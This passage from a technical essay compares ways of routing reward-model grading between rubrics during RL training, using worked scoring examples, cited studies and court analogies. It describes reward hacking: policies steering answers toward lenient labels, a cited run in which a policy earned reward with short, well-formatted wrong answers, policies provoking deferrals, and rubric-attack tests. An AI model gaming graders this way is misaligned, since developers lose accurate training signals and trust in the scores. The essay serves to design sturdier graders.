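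The default then largely determines the result. In the sickle-cell comparison, A wins if the default is the Chat rubric and nothing triggers the exception, while B wins if the default is accuracy. The stricter standard isn't always the safer default, as the early political classifier's handling of the NRA summary showed.

A developer also has to decide how sure the classifier must be before it applies an exception. For the sickle-cell pair, the costs of the two mistakes give an answer. Leaving an accuracy default for the Chat rubric is worthwhile only if

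0.1p > 3(1 − p),

which again gives a threshold of about 97%. The two thresholds match because both rules pick the answer with the higher expected score.

However, weighting finds the right threshold for each pair, while a default uses the same threshold for all of them. In another pair, A wins by 9 to 6 under Chat and B wins by 7 to 6 under Reasoning, so the break-even point is only a 25% probability of Chat. If the classifier gives Chat a 90% probability, A has an expected score of 8.7 against 6.1 for B, but a default with a 97% threshold would still choose B.

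### Weighting the standards

Weighting by confidence makes the score change gradually instead of jumping at the boundary, so a small incentive to move the label remains. Each percentage point of confidence that moves from Reasoning to Chat adds 0.02 to A's score, whereas under hard routing A gains nothing until it crosses the boundary and then gains 2 points at once.

Weighting also does little to correct confident mistakes. If the classifier is 99% sure of Chat, A still wins by about 6.98 to 6.91, even if the right label is Reasoning. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) proves a related result for networks that send each input to specialized parts of the model. Blending the parts gives nearly the same output as choosing one, except near the boundaries where the choice changes. The theorem is not about graders, but the same reasoning applies because a blend that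 gives one part nearly all the weight is almost a hard choice.

The policy may also learn whatever earns points most easily. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on mathematics, giving equal weight to the right answer, the right format and an acceptable length. In one run, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 in five steps while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The policy had learned to write short, correctly formatted wrong answers, which earned two of the three points.

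Training with fixed weights on three scores lowered a small Qwen3 model's average accuracy on three mathematics tests from 55.9% to 37.5%, even though the average of those scores rose from 46.0 to 75.4. When the researchers instead kept shifting weight toward scores that were low, unstable or no longer improving, accuracy reached 60.7%. Fixed weights do not always reduce accuracy, as they raised that of another model, DeepSeek-Math, from 8.5% to 15.9%.

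Yuan and colleagues weighted criteria within one task, but the same arithmetic applies when a grader weights whole standards. If points are easier to earn under the Chat rubric than for accuracy, a policy can raise its weighted score for a long time without becoming more accurate.

### Taking the lowest score

The lowest-score rule would block that shortcut, because an answer with perfect format but no correct result would score zero. It also removes the advantage of a lenient label, because making A look more like Chat doesn't help if the grader still scores it under Reasoning.

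But the rule discards a lot of information. If A improved its Chat score from 7 to 10, its reward would stay at 5. In the mathematics example, a policy that never found a correct answer would get zero every time and learn nothing, even about format. If one standard gives low scores to everything, those scores will determine nearly every comparison, so a developer has to put the standards on comparable scales first.

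Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that weighting and the lowest-score rule are two ends of one formula. Their work concerns uncertainty about an answer's reward, and they replace the uncertain reward r with

−β · log E[e^(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the possible rewards and β controls how cautious the grader is. As β becomes very large, the result approaches the ordinary average. As β approaches zero, it approaches the lowest possible reward.

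Applying the same formula to uncertainty about the standard offers a compromise. With β at 1 and the classifier 90% sure of Chat, A scores about 6.5 and B about 7.0. For A to win, the classifier must now be 98.5% sure of Chat, or 99.6% sure with β at 0.5. The formula makes the developer's caution explicit, but someone still has to choose β. It also assumes that the weights are probabilities, which they are not in a dispute about values.

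According to Hahami and colleagues, the lowest-score rule suits a developer who expects that a reward model could be wrong by almost any amount. They cite earlier work in which the rule did worse than averaging the scores when the reward models were few or too similar.

The rule also depends on how the list of plausible standards is chosen. The list has to exclude some standards, because a grader that scored every poem as a mathematical proof would give all poems low marks. But if a classifier reads the answer and drops standards that seem irrelevant, the jump returns, because A's score rises from 5 to 7 when Reasoning leaves the list. The list should therefore depend only on the prompt.

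### Routing each criterion

A grader that splits a task into criteria doesn't have to choose one label for the whole task. For the sickle-cell question, a program or a model with a medical reference could check the listed symptoms, and a judge could assess clarity and helpfulness. The reasons for the score are then easy to see, and a reviewer can correct one criterion without changing the others.

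With the same weights as before, A would still win by 7.0 to 6.9. The result could change if accuracy is essential and the grader, like RLR³, gives no reward when an essential criterion scores below 0.5. A scores 5 out of 10 for accuracy, exactly at that threshold, so it keeps its total. A stricter check that lowered this score to 4 would reduce A's total to 6.6 if accuracy were an ordinary criterion, but to zero if it were essential. Splitting the task therefore removes the jump between task categories but may create one between essential and ordinary criteria.

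This design takes more work than a single label because someone has to write the criteria, decide how to check each one and set their weights. Much of the original dispute can reappear in those decisions. Two people who disagree about whether the question is Chat or Reasoning will probably also disagree about whether accuracy deserves 40% or 60% of the weight.

### Deferring when the standards disagree

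Withholding a verdict in disputed cases avoids hiding a value judgment inside a score. But in the HUMAINE data that Pan and colleagues examined, allowing a winner only if it was not worse on any criterion left 22% of comparisons undecided. If training used 100,000 comparisons and a person needed two minutes to decide each unresolved one, the work would take more than 700 hours.

A developer with less time could focus on reviewing the least certain verdicts. Pan and colleagues weighted the criteria equally and picked a winner wherever they did not balance exactly. In 8.3% of those verdicts, two criteria favored the winner, one favored the loser and one was tied. That 8.3% included 54% of the verdicts that contradicted the person's overall choice.

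Learning people's priorities in advance can also reduce deferrals, but it was less reliable. Using a different dataset, MultiPref, Pan and colleagues narrowed the weights that the rule allowed for each of 80 raters, based on up to four of that rater's earlier choices. This settled 110 more comparisons. The rater had preferred one answer in 106 of them, and the rule chose the other answer in 16 of those 106 (15%).

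Deferral also fails if the grader doesn't detect the conflict. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs on which four human raters had all found the same conflict between criteria, and instructed GPT-6.1-sol to leave conflicts undecided. It still picked a winner in 16 of 45 usable judgments. It was following the rule, but it had found no conflict in those cases.

If a developer drops deferred pairs from training, the policy may learn to write answers that make the standards disagree. If A scored 6.8 under Chat, B would win under both standards and training would push the policy away from A. If A scored 7.0 under Chat but was no more accurate, the standards would disagree and the pair would be deferred. Dropping deferred pairs would therefore protect some weak answers.

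The person who receives a deferred case can also fail. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that human overseers can miss errors, intervene badly or add their own biases. In the worst case, an organization gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. A reviewer who must settle hundreds of pairs a day and cannot change the categories would be in roughly that position.

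### Escalating to a stronger judge

Sending difficult pairs to a stronger model takes less compute. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small reward model that also estimates how unfamiliar each pair is. Pairs above a set threshold go to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before it answers. For comparison, they also sent DeepSeek-R1 the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

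| Pairs sent to the stronger judge | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 68.0% |
| Just over 40%, the most unfamiliar | 91.6% | 81.9% |
| The same number at random | 89.1% | 77.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, escalating the most unfamiliar 42.5% of pairs produced 86% of the improvement gained by escalating all of them. The benefit to a trained policy was smaller. With about 18% of pairs escalated, the policy won 29.8% of its comparisons on the Arena-Hard test, against 28.5% with random escalation and 28.1% with none. One of the random runs finished at 26.5%, worse than no escalation, so differences of a point or so may be chance.

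Xu and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a case was to the small model rather than how close the two answers were. They reasoned that a stronger judge can help when the small model has seen too few similar cases, but adds little when people disagree. The same distinction applies to labels. A stronger model may recognize an unusual medical question that a small classifier missed, but it cannot determine whether accuracy should outweigh readability.

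### A second reviewer for the label

Xu and colleagues' stronger judge reviews the verdict. A developer could also have a person or another model review only the label. The reviewer would see the prompt, the label, the category definitions and the grader's reason, but not the answers or their scores. That would make it hard for the reviewer to choose a label to get a particular result.

Accuracy depends heavily on how much the reviewer defers to the grader. Suppose a grader labels 1,000 prompts and gets 900 right, and a reviewer working alone would also be right 90% of the time. If the reviewer always replaces the grader's label, 900 labels are still right, so the review has achieved nothing. Now suppose the reviewer overturns a label only when firmly convinced that it is wrong, which corrects 60 of the 100 wrong labels and spoils 9 of the 900 right ones. Then 951 labels are right. Clear-error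 review works better here because it uses both opinions.

The gain depends on the grader and the reviewer making different mistakes. As Yorke's study showed, versions of one model can all disagree with people in the same way, so a second copy of the grader might approve many of the labels that most need correction.

A reviewer who corrects labels one at a time also leaves the definitions unchanged. Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who correct individual outputs from people who watch for patterns and redesign the system. A grading system needs both kinds of people. If the reviewer keeps moving lists of symptoms from Chat to Reasoning, somebody should rewrite the definition that causes the mistake.

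### What the experiments compare

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test these designs against one another with the same policy and prompts. The closest is Wu and Lu's study, which compared several ways of combining four small reward models while training a policy. In one, all four models vote. Another also uses all four but gives a pair less influence when they disagree, which is a mild form of deferral.

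| How the preferred answer is chosen | Models used per pair | AlpacaEval 2 | Chat-Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model at random | 1 | 58.39 | 61.20 | 73.46 |
| Majority vote | 4 | 60.75 | 63.40 | 74.22 |
| Less weight when models disagree | 4 | 61.74 | 63.60 | 74.30 |
| Best single model for that test | 1 | 61.86 | 64.80 | 74.53 |
| BayesianRouter | 1 | 63.23 | 66.20 | 75.66 |

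Consulting all four models did not beat using the best one, which suggests that combining graders is no substitute for finding a good one. In practice a developer doesn't know in advance which model will be best. BayesianRouter did better without that knowledge, but its advantage nearly vanished on unfamiliar data. These reward models also have no written standards, so the study shows how well a system can choose between graders, not how it should handle a dispute about criteria.

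Two other papers offer methods that a direct comparison could use. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) describes a test in which one model attacks a rubric by writing answers meant to score highly. The attack succeeds if a dishonest answer scores at least as well as an honest one. A researcher could also have the attacker aim for a lenient label. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends grading the policy's answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If the gap between their scores grows, the policy is probably learning to score well with the training judge specifically. A constant gap would only mean that one judge is more generous.

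### The designs side by side

The table applies the five questions to each design.

| Design | Can the policy move the label? | Result in view? | Jump at the boundary | Reasons | Correction | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label from the prompt | Not unless it wrote part of the prompt | No | Full | One per prompt | Easy before training | Misses what only the answers show |
| Default with exceptions | Only if an exception depends on the answer | Only if an exception depends on the answer | Full, but at few boundaries | Needed only for exceptions | Check the exceptions | One threshold for very different cases |
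| Weighting by confidence | Yes, gradually, if the classifier reads answers | If the classifier reads answers | None | A number without an explanation | Hard to say what the number should be | Easy points can hide failures |
| Lowest score | Only by removing a standard from the list | No, if the list is fixed first | None while the list is fixed | The list of standards | Change the list | Ignores most improvements |
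| Criterion by criterion | No, if the criteria come first | No, if the criteria come first | Small, except for essential criteria | One per criterion | One criterion at a time | More criteria to write and check |
| Deferral | It can cause a disagreement to avoid a loss | Yes | From a loss to no verdict | Shows which standards conflict | A person decides | Reviewers' time |
| Second reviewer | Only if it can mislead both reviewers | No, if the answers are hidden | Same as the design under review | The reviewer needs them | Built in | Misses shared errors |

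Fixing the label from the prompt does best on the questions about influence, and it combines well with the other designs. For example, a developer could fix the label first, use a default when the prompt is unclear, and have a second reviewer check a sample. Weighting and the lowest-score rule are much safer if the weights or the list of standards come only from the prompt. Deferral is most useful for disputes about values, as long as deferred answers can still be penalized. Hard routing by a classifier that reads the answers looks worst, because the answers can influence the label and a change of label shifts the score more than in any other design.

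### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

In court, a party can argue against a label that would hurt it, as the lenders did in Macmillan's case. In training, if a policy words a medical answer so that it looks like creative writing, nobody argues for the medical standard unless the developer builds a reviewer to do so.

Courts also have to deal with their earlier decisions. When the Wisconsin court changed the label for immunity between spouses, it named the cases it was overruling. A grader usually has no access to its earlier labels, and retraining it can change thousands of them without notice. Judges also publish their reasons under their own names, so lawyers can attack weak reasoning in the next case. A grader may write an explanation for every label, but few people will read it.

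Scale makes errors harder to undo in training than in court. An appeal court can send a single case back, but training may use millions of scores, and each batch changes the model that writes the next answers. If a developer discovers a bad category halfway through, reversing the affected scores is not enough, and the safest remedy is usually to return to an earlier copy of the model and train again.

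Graders have some advantages over courts. A developer can hide the answers from the classifier, while a judge nearly always knows what each side wants. A developer can also regrade the same answers under another label. American courts let plaintiffs choose their claims partly out of respect for that choice, but a developer has no similar reason to let a policy choose its category. It is the users who have a stake in the label, and they normally never see it.

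### Audit records in place of reasons

One reply to the comparison's limits is that good records can partly replace published reasons. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, makes such a proposal for American government agencies, which recently reported more than 3,600 uses of AI. Because courts cannot examine every decision that an AI system helps to make, Caputo suggests that they check whether the agency has audited the system for quality, fairness and accuracy, and defer more to agencies that have done this well. Caputo calls this standard *deference to audit*.

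To support the proposal, each agency would keep a file on every AI system, recording the system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. A significant change to the system would also trigger a new official process, because updating a model can amount to changing the rule it applies. Since one audit can cover many decisions, Caputo expects the cost of oversight to grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

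The same idea could determine how closely a reviewer checks a grader's labels. Suppose a developer checks 200 labels in each category and finds two errors in mathematics and 30 in medical advice. The reviewer could then accept most mathematics labels and judge the medical ones afresh. Setting deference by category is more precise than using one level for the whole grader, and it directs people's time to the categories that need it.

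Ordinary logs would not be enough for such an audit. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) argues that a record can establish a legal fact about an AI system only if it shows what kinds of events occurred and how they are connected. For example, a log showing that one agent read a confidential file and another sent a message cannot establish that confidential information leaked unless it also records that the message drew on the file.

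A grader's log that contains only prompts, answers and scores cannot show whether an answer influenced its own label. The log would also need to include the label, the version of the definitions, everything the classifier read and when it chose the label. Janssen has planned an experiment in which experts try to answer such questions from plain logs and from richer records, but has not yet reported results. Janssen also stresses that a complete record can still be false.

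Auditors cannot tell from records whether the labels were right, so they also need people to label a sample independently. Those people should preferably not work for the team that built the grader, because a developer auditing its own categories is in much the same position as a company classifying its own product under the AI Act.

Caputo's history of administrative law also shows how record-keeping can become a burden. A recent change to one number in an American air-quality rule took three years, drew 700,000 comments and required a 200-page explanation. A developer who had to prepare a similar file for every new category might stop improving the categories. But a trigger that excluded small changes would miss important ones, as Yorke's comparison of configurations showed. Developers should therefore recheck a sample of labels even when they change only the classifier's prompt, though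 they may not need a full audit.
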